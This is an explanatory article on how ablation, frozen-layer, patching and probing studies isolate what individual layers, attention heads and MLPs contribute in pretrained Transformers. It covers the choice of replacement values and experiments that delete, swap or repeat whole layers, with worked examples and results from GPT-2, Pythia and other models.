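# What ablation and frozen-layer studies reveal about the inner layers of pretrained Transformers

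## What is a layer in a Transformer, and how can its contribution be isolated?

A Transformer is a neural network that represents each piece of a text as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes those vectors through a stack of layers of the same design. Nearly all large language models are Transformers. The design determines what kind of computation a layer can perform, and training sets the numbers in it. A researcher who knows both still doesn't know what the tenth layer of forty contributes, or whether the model would work without it.

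Ablation studies and frozen-layer studies both investigate what a layer contributes. In an ablation study, researchers remove part of a trained network and measure what changes. In a frozen-layer study, they hold some layers fixed, train the rest, and measure how well the resulting network performs. Both methods depend on how a Transformer turns text into a prediction.

### From tokens to a prediction

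A language model processes text as tokens, which may be whole words or smaller word pieces. It first looks up each input token's vector in an embedding table, which holds one vector for every token in the model's vocabulary. These vectors have hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Each layer has two sublayers. The first is attention, the only place where information passes from one token position to another. It consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a query vector for the current position, and a key vector and a value vector for that position and every earlier one. The dot product of the query with each key, divided by the square root of the head's width, gives a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the values, multiplied by an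 output matrix. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write the sublayer's output as a sum over heads, which is why a researcher can delete one head and leave the others in that sublayer unchanged.

The second sublayer is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP (many papers call it a feed-forward network). It processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original width. In the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, the vector goes from 768 numbers to 3,072 and back.

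Most current models normalise the vector entering each sublayer. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm, the simpler variant in models such as Llama 2, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square.

Neither sublayer replaces the vector that it receives. Each one adds its output to it. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the update for layer l as follows, where h is the running vector, a the output of attention and m the output of the MLP:

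a(l) = Attention(Norm(h(l)))

m(l) = MLP(Norm(h(l) + a(l)))

h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

After the last layer, the model normalises the vector at each position once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score per vocabulary entry. Softmax turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities for the next token.

The numbers in all these matrices come mostly from pretraining, the long first phase of training on a large body of text. The most common kind of language model is trained to predict the next token from the tokens before it, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains. Other models, such as Google's BERT, learn to fill in hidden tokens from the text on both sides. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) calls the two kinds autoregressive and masked. Developers then apply the pretrained model by prompting it or by fine-tuning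 it, which means training it further on a narrower set of data. Nothing in the pretraining objective specifies what any layer should do. Error is measured only on the final prediction, so any division of labour among the layers arose because it lowered that error, and researchers have to discover it afterwards.

### The residual stream and a layer's contribution

The running vector h is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) centred their account of the architecture on it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, the stream is the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. It performs no computation itself. Layers "read" from it by multiplying it by a matrix and "write" to it by adding a vector, and what one layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

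Because the update is a sum, one subtraction isolates what a layer added:

contribution of layer l = h(l+1) − h(l) = a(l) + m(l)

The subtraction also works for models that arrange the sublayers differently. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) notes that the GPT-NeoX family, which includes the Pythia models common in interpretability research, computes attention and MLP in parallel from the same input. Subtracting then gives their joint contribution. However, removing attention alone changes the input to the same layer's MLP only in the sequential design.

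Csordás and colleagues measure a layer's relative contribution by dividing the length of its output vector, a(l) + m(l), by the length of the residual stream it is added to, h(l). They also take the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A cosine near zero suggests that the layer writes something new, a negative cosine that it erases, and a positive cosine that it strengthens what was there. They caution that when a layer erases one thing and writes another, the cosine can hide the new part. Late layers can also look small because the stream tends to grow as outputs accumulate, while normalisation gives every sublayer an input of similar scale. An output of the same length therefore changes the stream's direction less near the top.

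The size of a layer's contribution is a poor guide to its function, because many signals share the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that an MLP typically has four times as many hidden units as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers have a hundred times as many hidden units as the stream has dimensions to carry their outputs. Subtracting a layer's input from its output gives the sum of the signals the layer adds, but doesn't show what later layers do with that sum.

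### The methods and their questions

Ablation tests whether a component is needed by removing its contribution and measuring what changes. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common implementation, a gate that multiplies the component's output by 1 or 0 before it is added to the residual stream. The equivalent for a whole layer is to skip it by setting h(l+1) equal to h(l). Values other than zero can also replace the missing output, and the choice matters because a replacement can give later layers off-distribution inputs, meaning activations unlike any they receive in normal use.

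Freezing keeps chosen weights fixed while other weights are trained, which tests whether what the fixed layers compute is reusable. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes one example, model stitching, in which researchers join the lower layers of one frozen network to the upper layers of another and train only a linear map (with an added constant) between them. This map is enough to connect independently trained networks with little loss of performance, so the upper layers can use representations that were not part of their training, once the map has translated them.

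Activation patching takes a component's activation on one input and inserts it while the network processes another. If the output shifts towards the answer for the first input, the inserted activation carried information that caused the shift. Patching therefore tests whether a component carries this particular information to the output, while ablation tests only whether the component matters.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a layer's frozen activations to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech or the sentiment of a sentence. It tests whether the information can be read at that layer.

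The logit lens addresses a narrower version of the same question by estimating which next tokens an intermediate layer already favours. It applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix W to the stream at layer l, and treats the result, Norm(h(l)) W, as a prediction. Belrose and colleagues point out that this amounts to setting the contributions of all remaining layers to zero. The lens needs no training and works reasonably well on GPT-2, but it can fail on other models. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the token it ranks first is often the input token rather than a plausible continuation. An early layer may represent a prediction in a form that the unembedding does not fit, in which case the lens returns noise even though the information is there. Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens adds a trained correction for each layer.

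### Measuring a change in the output

Most of these experiments compare two probability distributions over the vocabulary, one from the intact model and one from the altered model. Top-1 agreement is the share of positions at which both rank the same token first. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, uses the whole distribution. If p is the intact distribution and q the altered one, then

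KL(p, q) = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)],

with the sum over all vocabulary entries v. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as q gives low probability to tokens that p considers likely. It is not symmetric: swapping p and q generally changes the result.

Top-1 agreement and KL divergence can disagree about how much an ablation matters. For example, with a vocabulary of three tokens, one ablation might change the probabilities from (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). The top token changes, but the KL divergence is only 0.022 (with natural logarithms). A second ablation might change (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) to (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The top token stays the same, but the divergence is 0.55, about twenty-five times larger. Judged by top-1 agreement alone, the second ablation would seem harmless, even though it cuts the top token's probability by more than half.

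Researchers also use task scores, the logit of a single token, or the difference between the logits of two candidate answers. The difference is often preferable to a single logit because adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) uses both KL divergence and task scores to study a set of adapters, which are small trained additions to a model's weight matrices. When adapters were removed one at a time, the MLP adapters had a larger effect on KL divergence than the attention adapters. Benchmark scores showed the same pattern. Without the attention adapters, the model still beat the version with no adapters, but without the MLP adapters it did badly and fell below that version on one of three tasks.

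### Direct and total effect

A component can affect the output directly, through the contribution that stays in the residual stream and reaches the unembedding. It can also affect the output indirectly, because later layers take that contribution as input, which changes their own outputs. A model with two coordinates is enough to separate the two effects.

Suppose the stream starts at (1, 0) and the output is its final first coordinate. Layer 1 adds (0, 2), which gives (1, 2). Layer 2 adds half of the second coordinate to the first, which gives (2, 2), so the output is 2. Without layer 1, the second coordinate is 0, so layer 2 adds nothing and the output is 1. The total effect of layer 1 is therefore 1. Its direct effect is 0 because it adds nothing to the first coordinate, so all of its effect comes through layer 2.

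| Component | What it adds to the stream | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Layer 1 | (0, 2) | 0 | 1 |
| Layer 2 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

The direct effects add up to the output, which is 2. The total effects add up to 3, because removing either layer destroys the same unit of output. Percentages of "importance" from ablation therefore need not add up to 100, and a researcher cannot divide credit among layers by removing them one at a time.

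*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) gives general definitions of a component's total and direct effects. The total effect, which ablation measures, is the change in the model's output when the component's value is replaced and everything after it recomputes. The direct effect is the change when the value is replaced but every other component keeps its value from the original run. Multiplying the component's output by the unembedding measures the direct effect, apart from whatever the replacement value itself contributes. In a real model, the final normalisation divides by the size of the whole residual stream, so altering one contribution would rescale all the others. The researchers therefore fix the divisor at its original value.

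Components of real models lie at both extremes. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers in a language model with 7 billion parameters had large total effects on factual answers but almost no direct effect, like layer 1 in the example. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes attention heads that map an item to the next in a sequence, such as Monday to Tuesday, and reports that the direct effect is the largest part of their total effect.

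Direct contributions can also be positive or negative, so they partly cancel. In the eighteen models that Oskin examined, the contributions against the predicted token are typically several times larger than the net contribution in its favour. He measures single MLP units and single attention-head channels, which are much smaller than layers. In one twelve-layer model, 53 of these components account for ninety per cent of a prediction by net contribution, 13 are necessary, meaning that removing them changes the answer, and 8 are sufficient to produce the answer with all others at that position set to zero. Eight components chosen at random did not produce the answer in any of 115 predictions. The results come from a single-author preprint, and the detailed counts come from one small model, but they show that there are at least three ways to decide which components matter, and that these give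 different answers even for one token.

### Information that is present and information that is used

Studies of inner layers often conflate the claim that a layer contains some information with the claim that the model uses it. Suppose we add a third coordinate to the stream in the two-coordinate model. Layer 1 sets it to 1 when the input is in French and to 0 otherwise, and neither layer 2 nor the output depends on it. A probe on the stream after layer 1 will identify French with perfect accuracy, but erasing the coordinate won't change any output. Ferrando and colleagues point out that in real models too, an accurate probe shows a correlation between activations and labels, which is not evidence that the model uses the information when it predicts.

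A readout can also miss information that the model uses. In the same model, the logit lens shows no change after layer 1 because the first coordinate is still 1, yet half of the final output depends on what layer 1 wrote.

Belrose and colleagues therefore argue for testing any readout with an intervention. On their test, altering a direction in the stream that matters to the probe should also change the model's output, and in a similar way. If the output changes, that is good evidence that the model uses the direction, provided that the altered activations remain realistic. If the output doesn't change, that is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use it. For example, suppose that layer 1 writes 2 into both the second and the third coordinate, and that layer 2 adds half of whichever is larger. Erasing either coordinate alone leaves the output at 2, while erasing both lowers it to 1.

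## What should stand in for a component that has been removed?

Later layers of a Transformer compute on whatever the residual stream contains, so a researcher who removes an attention head or a layer has to replace its output with another value. Zero is the obvious choice because it adds nothing to the stream, though *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. An ablation therefore measures the combined effect of losing the component's contribution and of later layers reacting to the replacement.

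### Five replacement values

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes the common choices of replacement in one notation. A(x) is the component's value on input x, and M(x, a) is the model's output on x when that value is replaced with a and everything after the component is recomputed. The intact model's output is M(x) = M(x, A(x)). X and X' are inputs drawn independently from the same set, and E is an average over that set.

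Zero ablation: M(x, 0)

Mean ablation: M(x, E[A(X')])

Resample ablation: M(x, A(X'))

Counterfactual ablation: M(x, A(π(x)))

Optimal ablation: M(x, a*), where a* is the constant a that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

In counterfactual ablation, π is a rule that turns the input x into a similar input without the information under study. For example, in the indirect object identification (IOI) task, GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John", and a counterfactual prompt has other names in the same places. In optimal ablation, L measures how far the ablated model's output is from the intact model's, usually as a KL divergence.

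Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation remove all the information a component carried about the current input x, because the replacement doesn't depend on x. Counterfactual ablation may leave some of that information, because the counterfactual prompt π(x) shares most of its words with x. It also needs pairs of prompts that match token by token, which are hard to construct for many tasks. For instance, adding "not" to a sentence shifts every later word by one position.

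### A worked example

Suppose a component outputs 9 when the subject of a sentence is singular and 11 when it is plural, and both are equally common. Later layers subtract 10 and double the result to get the logit of "are" relative to "is", the only other option. On normal inputs this logit is −2 or +2, so the model gives the correct verb a probability of 0.88.

| Method | Replacement value | Difference from 10 | Average KL divergence |
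|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −10 | 9.6 |
| Mean | 10 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Resample | 9 or 11 at random | −1 or +1 | 0.76 |
| Counterfactual (singular and plural exchanged) | 11 for singular, 9 for plural | +1 or −1 | 1.52 |
| Optimal | 10 | 0 | 0.33 |

Zero ablation moves the difference ten times further from the midpoint than any natural input does, and the model predicts "is" with near certainty in every sentence. Mean ablation removes only the signal about the subject, so the model gives each verb a probability of 0.5. Resampling supplies the value for the wrong class about half the time, and in those cases the model is confidently wrong. All three methods destroy the same information, but the measured damage is almost thirty times as large under zero ablation as under mean ablation.

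A component's output can have a constant part, say 10, and a part that varies with the input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) applies this decomposition to attention heads. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation keeps the average and removes only the variation around it. The average depends on the inputs the researcher chooses. If they are all prompts for one task, the average keeps whatever the component supplies to all of them, so mean ablation can't reveal that contribution.

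The mean can also be a bad replacement. In the example, the mean is 10, a value the component never outputs. If another layer used the size of the difference from 10 and ignored its sign, it would receive 1 on every natural input and 0 under mean ablation. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant when the later computation is linear in the component's value and the error is squared distance, but most later computation in a Transformer is not linear. *Causal scrubbing*, which describes a method for testing explanations of a model's behaviour, prefers resampling for the related reason that zero and mean ablation both destroy properties of the distribution of activations.

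### Damage unrelated to the missing information

Li and Janson use "deletion" for the loss of information about the input and "spoofing" for the harm done by the replacement value. Spoofing can make the model treat one input as another, for example when resampling makes it read a plural subject as singular. The replacement can also contradict information that other components still carry. Later layers then receive a combination that never occurred in training, and their outputs may be incoherent because they were never trained to handle it.

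On IOI, for example, resampling often inserts an activation from an unrelated word, because the prompts follow several sentence templates. In a second task, Greater-Than, all prompts share one template, and the model has to complete a sentence such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. Li and Janson searched for circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that reproduce the model's behaviour on a task when everything else is ablated. Under resampling, one optimised circuit for IOI had a KL divergence of 1.78 from the full model, compared with 0.056 for one on Greater-Than. Under mean ablation, the figures were 0.26 and 0.033.

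The values of different components are so closely related that almost any intervention produces a combination that never occurs in normal use. This causes damage only if later layers respond to the difference. Developers can train a model to tolerate zeros by using dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training. The model then learns to treat a zero as missing information. However, dropout also encourages the model to spread the same computation over many components, which makes it harder to locate a function in any one of them.

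### The constant that does least harm

Optimal ablation is meant to measure the effect of deleting a component with as little spoofing as possible. It replaces the component's output with the constant that minimizes expected loss. There is no formula for this constant, so Li and Janson start from the component's mean output on the task and adjust it by stochastic gradient descent, keeping the model's weights fixed. With the exact optimum, no other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average, because the expected loss under a random replacement is an average of the losses under particular constants and can't be lower than the smallest of them. Any additional damage under zero, mean or resample ablation must therefore come from the replacement value.

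To measure this additional damage, they ablated each of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs on IOI.

| Method | Mean rise in KL divergence | Optimal ablation's rise as a share of this method's (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
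| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, almost nine tenths of the damage under zero ablation did not come from missing information. The last column shows that the choice of replacement also changes how components rank. Optimal ablation gives the ranking closest to counterfactual ablation's, without needing matched prompts.

Results for circuits also depend on the ablation method. When Li and Janson kept 1,000 of the 32,491 connections they count in GPT-2 Small for IOI, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a KL divergence 32 per cent lower than the best under counterfactual ablation, 62 per cent lower than under mean ablation and 88 per cent lower than under resampling. The method also affected how circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand compared with other circuits. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size improved on the manual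 one by 29 per cent for IOI and 42 per cent for Greater-Than. Under the other methods, circuits with fewer connections improved on it by 84 to 85 per cent for IOI and 70 to 84 per cent for Greater-Than. Li and Janson infer that those methods had penalised the manual circuits for spoofing, which is reasonable but assumes that the manual circuits were roughly right.

A more serious objection is that trained constants might make an arbitrary set of components perform the task. Li and Janson checked this by running the same procedure, with shortened training of the constants, on random circuits of similar size. The random circuits had an average divergence of 2.72 on IOI, against 0.18 for the optimised circuit, so the constants alone do not produce the behaviour. Li and Janson acknowledge that the constants could still activate a mechanism the model doesn't normally use for the task.

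The choice of replacement can change which layers appear to matter. In an experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Li and Janson removed the subject of a prompt, such as "Eiffel Tower", and then restored the original outputs of five consecutive attention layers at the last token. When they replaced the subject with an optimal constant, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6 per cent of the lost probability of the correct answer. When they used random noise, as earlier work had, the layers looked more alike. No group of five recovered more than 20.2 per cent, and groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 7.0 per cent on average, compared with 1.7 per cent with the constant.

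### A circuit that grows under zero ablation

If zero ablation causes additional damage, it should also make more components look necessary. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, found this when they pruned GPT-2 Small for a single task, predicting the last letter of a three-letter acronym. Their algorithm starts at the last layer and ablates one component at a time, permanently removing each one whose ablation raises the KL divergence by less than a set threshold. Zero ablation deletes the component, while mean ablation replaces it with a constant vector.

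At the same threshold, zero ablation generally left a larger model than mean ablation. Zero ablation allowed a size reduction of only about 20 per cent before accuracy fell to zero. Mean ablation produced a model 33 per cent smaller that kept just two attention heads and all the MLPs, and it answered every validation prompt correctly. These sizes exclude the embedding and unembedding matrices. The proposed explanation is that zero ablation pushes later components off-distribution.

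The smaller circuit may be incomplete. Earlier work identified eight heads for the acronym task, but the models pruned with mean ablation kept only a fifth of these on average when all MLPs stayed in place. García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest that some of the missing heads contribute little and that others can be approximated by a constant. A head that matters mainly for its average output would look important under zero ablation and dispensable under mean ablation. Both results would be correct, because mean ablation removes only the variation in the head's output, while zero ablation also removes the average.

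### When the choice matters less

Much of this evidence comes from GPT-2, which may be unusually sensitive to the choice of replacement value. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares zero and mean ablation of units associated with particular grammatical phenomena in seven models. The accuracy drops from the two methods correlate at 0.988 to 0.999 in five models (Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral), 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. In those five models, average activations are close to zero, so the two methods insert nearly the same value, whereas GPT-2's averages are often far from zero.

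Other recent comparisons fit this explanation. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 40.6 per cent under zero ablation and 36.3 per cent under mean ablation. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for weights rather than activations. Setting the weights to the mean of the whole weight matrix, a tiny value, instead of to zero changed the KL divergence by only about 2 per cent at the median.

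On GPT-2 Small, the choice of replacement matters more. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks heads by how much damage removing each one does, and tests whether the ranking picks out backup heads, which take over when another head fails. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ranking scores 0.603 with zero ablation, 0.691 with resampling and 0.753 with the mean. But *Beyond Importance* (2026) finds that, in the same model, the first layer's MLP has the largest effect on factual recall under zero ablation, mean ablation and swapping between inputs, though the size of the effects varies.

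Replacement methods that give similar results in one test may give different results in another. When Oskin replaced the components that his method had identified as necessary for a prediction, the prediction failed in 81 per cent of cases with zeros, 74 per cent with means and 75 per cent with resampled values. When he kept only those components and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33 per cent of cases with zeros, 5 per cent with means and 3 per cent with resampled values. The second test replaces many more components, so the effects of the replacements accumulate. Zeros probably preserve the prediction most often because they add nothing that competes with the remaining components, whereas resampled outputs may favour a different token. Oskin's finding that eight components suffice for a prediction also relied on zeros, so it may not hold with other replacements.

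The choice of replacement can also affect which research methods appear to work. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tests methods that use gradients to estimate a component's importance without removing it. Several of these methods do well when the test replaces activations with those from another input, but much worse when it replaces them with zeros.

### Controls that make a drop readable

A fall in performance after an ablation means little without a comparison, because removing any part of a network may do some harm. The basic control is to remove the same number of randomly chosen components of the same kind. In the Llama-3.1-8B experiment, zeroing five random heads lowered the mathematics score by 6.0 per cent (standard deviation 5.8), so most of the 40.6 per cent drop from removing the selected heads was specific to them. The difference was much smaller in the grammar experiment, where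 mean ablation of the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.88 per cent on average, compared with 5.82 per cent for random units. Reporting only the first figure would greatly overstate how specialised the selected units are. Where possible, the random components should also match the selected ones in depth and output size, since a few early components with large outputs could do more damage whatever their function.

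Using more than one metric also helps. In the singular and plural example, accuracy is 50 per cent under zero, mean and resample ablation, so accuracy alone can't distinguish them. Li and Janson compare the ablated model's predictions with the intact model's, and note that comparing them with the correct answers can give a different result. If a component changes individual predictions without making them better or worse overall, removing it will raise the KL divergence from the intact model but leave the task score unchanged.

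Researchers can also repeat the ablation with several replacement values. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) did this for the sixteen heads of a small two-layer model throughout its training. Zero, mean and resample ablation gave mostly similar curves, but one head had a peak under zero ablation that didn't appear under the other methods. Without the comparison, researchers could have mistaken that peak for a stage in the head's development. Resampling separated the types of head most clearly, but the differences between methods were small enough that the team used mean ablation by default.

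When only zero ablation causes a large drop in performance, the model may depend on the component's constant output, or the zero may have disrupted later layers. *Thinking Sparks!* uses zero ablation anyway, because the versions of mean ablation it tried often failed to distinguish between groups of heads. It treats a large drop only as evidence that complete removal of the head harms the model, not as an estimate of how much the head's input-specific signal contributes.

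## What happens when whole layers are deleted, reordered or repeated?

Deleting a whole layer is zero ablation on a larger scale. In a network whose layers replace their input, this would give the next layer an input unlike any it received in training. Deletion does less damage in residual networks, because their layers add to their input instead. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016), Andreas Veit, Michael Wilber and Serge Belongie found that deleting single layers from residual image classifiers reduced performance only slightly.

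"Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks" explains this tolerance by counting the routes a signal can take to the output. In a residual network with two layers, there are four: around both layers, through the first only, through the second only, or through both. Each additional layer doubles the number, so a network with n layers has 2^n routes. Deleting one layer removes half of them, whereas a network without residual connections has only one route, which any deletion cuts. The count treats the routes as separable, which nonlinear layers don't guarantee. It therefore makes tolerance to deletion plausible but doesn't predict how much damage a given deletion will do.

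### Deleting one layer at a time

Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment on a Transformer, Pythia 6.9B. They skipped each of its 32 layers in turn and measured the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative log probability the model gives to the actual next token. They found that only the first layer was crucial.

Their paper also offers a reason why the other layers matter so little individually. If F is the vector a layer adds to the stream, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the stream (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), then to a first approximation

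change in loss due to the layer ≈ F · g.

A negative product means the layer lowers the loss. Belrose and colleagues measured the cosine between F and g in Pythia 6.9B and found it negative at least 95 per cent of the time in every layer. Its magnitude never exceeded 0.05, which is small, but only one in twenty cosines between random vectors with the same 8.4 million entries falls below −0.0006. Each layer therefore seems to push the stream slightly towards a better prediction, and deleting a layer removes one of 32 such pushes. The approximation ignores how later layers react to the missing output, so it can't explain why the first layer is different.

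Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted each layer in turn from four sizes of GPT-2 and four of Pythia, ranging from 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. After each deletion, they ran the model on a million tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection, and compared its predictions with the intact model's. They also tested sixteen models, including versions of Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, on three benchmarks: HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues), ARC-Easy (school science questions) and LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage).

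In the NeurIPS conference version of their paper, Lad and colleagues (2025) report that models keep 72 to 95 per cent of their original top-1 accuracy after a layer deletion or swap, without any retraining. This figure measures how often the altered model's top prediction matches the intact model's, not how often it is correct. The range has to exclude the first layer, because removing it is catastrophic in every model. Without that layer, a model spreads its probability over many tokens rather than getting stuck on one, as if it had little information about the input. Deleting middle layers does much less harm. Benchmark scores follow the same pattern, dropping steeply when layers at either end are deleted and staying fairly stable for the layers in between.

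Lad and colleagues infer that the first layer is an extension of the embedding and turns token vectors into the form that the rest of the network uses. *Is One Layer Enough?* (Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) supports this with a different kind of Transformer. It examined six tabular foundation models, which use the labelled rows of a table to predict the labels of the others. On 49 two-class datasets, skipping an early layer generally did the most damage, and skipping a middle or late layer did little or none. Skipping early layers did less damage in TabICL and LimiX-2M than in the other models. Both process the table more heavily before it reaches the main stack. LimiX-16M, which lacks LimiX-2M's preprocessing, depends more on its first few layers. These differences make sense if the preprocessing already does some of the conversion, leaving less for the first layer.

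In the language-model experiment, a single layer is a twelfth of GPT-2 Small but only a forty-eighth of GPT-2 XL, so the same percentage represents a different degree of robustness in each. Lad and colleagues also used zero ablation, because it was the natural counterpart to their swaps. Some of the measured damage may therefore come from losing a layer's average output, as it did for single heads and MLPs in GPT-2 Small.

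### Swapping neighbouring layers

In the swap experiment, Lad and colleagues ran layer l + 1 before layer l and left everything else in place. The swap removes no weights, but it gives each of the two layers an input it wasn't trained on. For comparison, they also deleted one of the swapped layers, so that 1-2-4-3-5 became 1-2-4-5.

Swapping adjacent layers in the middle of the network did less harm than deleting one. The reason is easiest to see by writing out the stream after two layers, A and B:

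Intact: h + A(h) + B(h + A(h))

Swapped: h + B(h) + A(h + B(h))

A deleted: h + B(h)

Suppose neither layer's output depends on what the other adds. Then B(h + A(h)) equals B(h), A(h + B(h)) equals A(h), and the first two lines are identical. Swapping the layers changes nothing, while the deletion still removes all of A(h). A swap therefore tests how much two neighbouring layers depend on each other, but gives little evidence of whether either is useful. Lad and colleagues take their result as a sign that some operations in the middle of the network can run in either order, though they say this needs further experiments.

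They also compared layers' outputs before and after a swap in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL. A moved layer generally produced an output similar to the one it had produced in its original position. In the first half of the network, though, the output of an MLP that ran one step early was even closer to that of the MLP it replaced than to its own original output, which suggests that neighbouring MLPs there do overlapping work. Around the midpoint, the similarity to the replaced MLP fell sharply, and the outputs of neighbouring MLPs became nearly perpendicular. Late MLPs therefore seem to do more specialised work, even where changing their order does little harm.

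Moving the last layer has less predictable effects. Swapping it with the one before ruined some models' predictions, but the GPT-2 models largely kept theirs. Lad and colleagues suggest that GPT-2's dropout during training and the greater number of layers in GPT-2 XL may help explain why GPT-2's layers behave more smoothly than Pythia's.

Other evidence suggests that tolerance to reordering depends on training and isn't a general property of residual networks. The tabular models were much more sensitive to swaps than language models, even though they survived most deletions. Balef and colleagues suggest that successive layers may have adapted to each other so closely that their order matters, or that a swap may be harder to recover from than a deletion because it disturbs two layers at once. The second explanation applies equally to language models, so it can't account for the difference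 between them.

Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *From Growing to Looping*. They trained language models with the same width and effective depth of 24 layers, but different rules for which layers share weights. One model had only four distinct layers, which it ran six times in sequence. Swapping a single pair of layers in the middle of this model did much more damage than in a standard model, both on LAMBADA and on a task that requires keeping track of variables. Another model, which had four unshared layers at each end and looped only a four-layer block between them, was about as robust as the standard model. Kapl and colleagues conclude that a looped network benefits from separate layers at the beginning and end. This matches the deletion results, in which removing the end layers harms a language model most.

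### Repeating one layer and repeating a block

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun and colleagues skipped, reordered and repeated layers of language models. As Balef and colleagues summarise the results, a model can lose some of its middle layers without catastrophic failure, but repeating a single layer severely degrades its performance. Repetition gives a model more computation without more weights, and it should have helped, or at least done no harm, if each layer merely improved the prediction a little.

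If a layer adds A(h) to the residual stream h, running it twice gives h + A(h) + A(h + A(h)), and the effect of the second pass depends on A. Suppose A moves a coordinate halfway from its current value to a target of 1. Starting from 0, the first pass gives 0.5 and the second gives 0.75, so repetition helps, with smaller updates as the coordinate nears the target. Now suppose A adds 1 whenever another coordinate indicates that the subject is plural. Starting from 0 again, the first pass gives the correct value of 1. The second pass adds another 1, because the update doesn't depend on the coordinate's current value. The result is 2, which later layers may never have received as input.

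Repeating several layers as a block can avoid this problem. As an invented example, suppose a prompt sets a = 3, b = a and c = b, and then asks for c. One layer might look up what the current variable refers to and write the answer to a temporary place in the residual stream. A second layer might move that answer to the place where the first layer reads its input, and clear the temporary place. One pass through both layers gets from c to b. Repeating only the first layer would just write b again, but repeating the pair gets from b to a, and a third pass gets to 3. For repetition to help in this way, the block has to leave the stream in a form that its own first layer can use.

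Whether a real model meets this condition seems to depend on how it was trained. Kapl and colleagues compared a standard model with two models grown in depth, which start shallow and reach full depth as copies of their middle layers are inserted at several points in training. The copies can then change independently, so a grown model ends up with as many distinct weights as the standard one. The largest models had 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on about 400 billion tokens.

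Repeating a block of four middle layers at test time up to doubled the grown models' accuracy on a task that involves copying words, while the standard model rarely benefited. The first extra pass produced most of the gain. Accuracy usually peaked with the second and often fell with further passes. The grown models had been built by duplicating blocks, and the size of their attention outputs relative to the residual stream rose and fell in a cycle of four layers. A middle block in such a model therefore probably leaves the stream in a form close to the one it received. Nothing in the standard model's training encouraged this.

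Training with the repetition helps both kinds of model, and the grown model is the better of the two. In the last phase of pretraining, Kapl and colleagues raised the share of mathematical text to 20 per cent and gave some models one extra pass through a four-layer block. The scores below are percentages, and layer numbers start at 0. "Reasoning primitives" are short tests of copying and variable tracking.

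| Model | Block with an extra pass | Math word problems | Reasoning primitives | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 32.99 | 39.20 | 10.61 |
| Standard | Layers 8–11 | 34.75 | 40.90 | 12.59 |
| Standard | Layers 12–15 | 34.02 | 39.84 | 11.75 |
| Grown | None | 35.54 | 52.60 | 13.34 |
| Grown | Layers 8–11 | 38.84 | 54.84 | 17.36 |
| Grown | Layers 12–15 | 38.14 | 56.60 | 15.47 |

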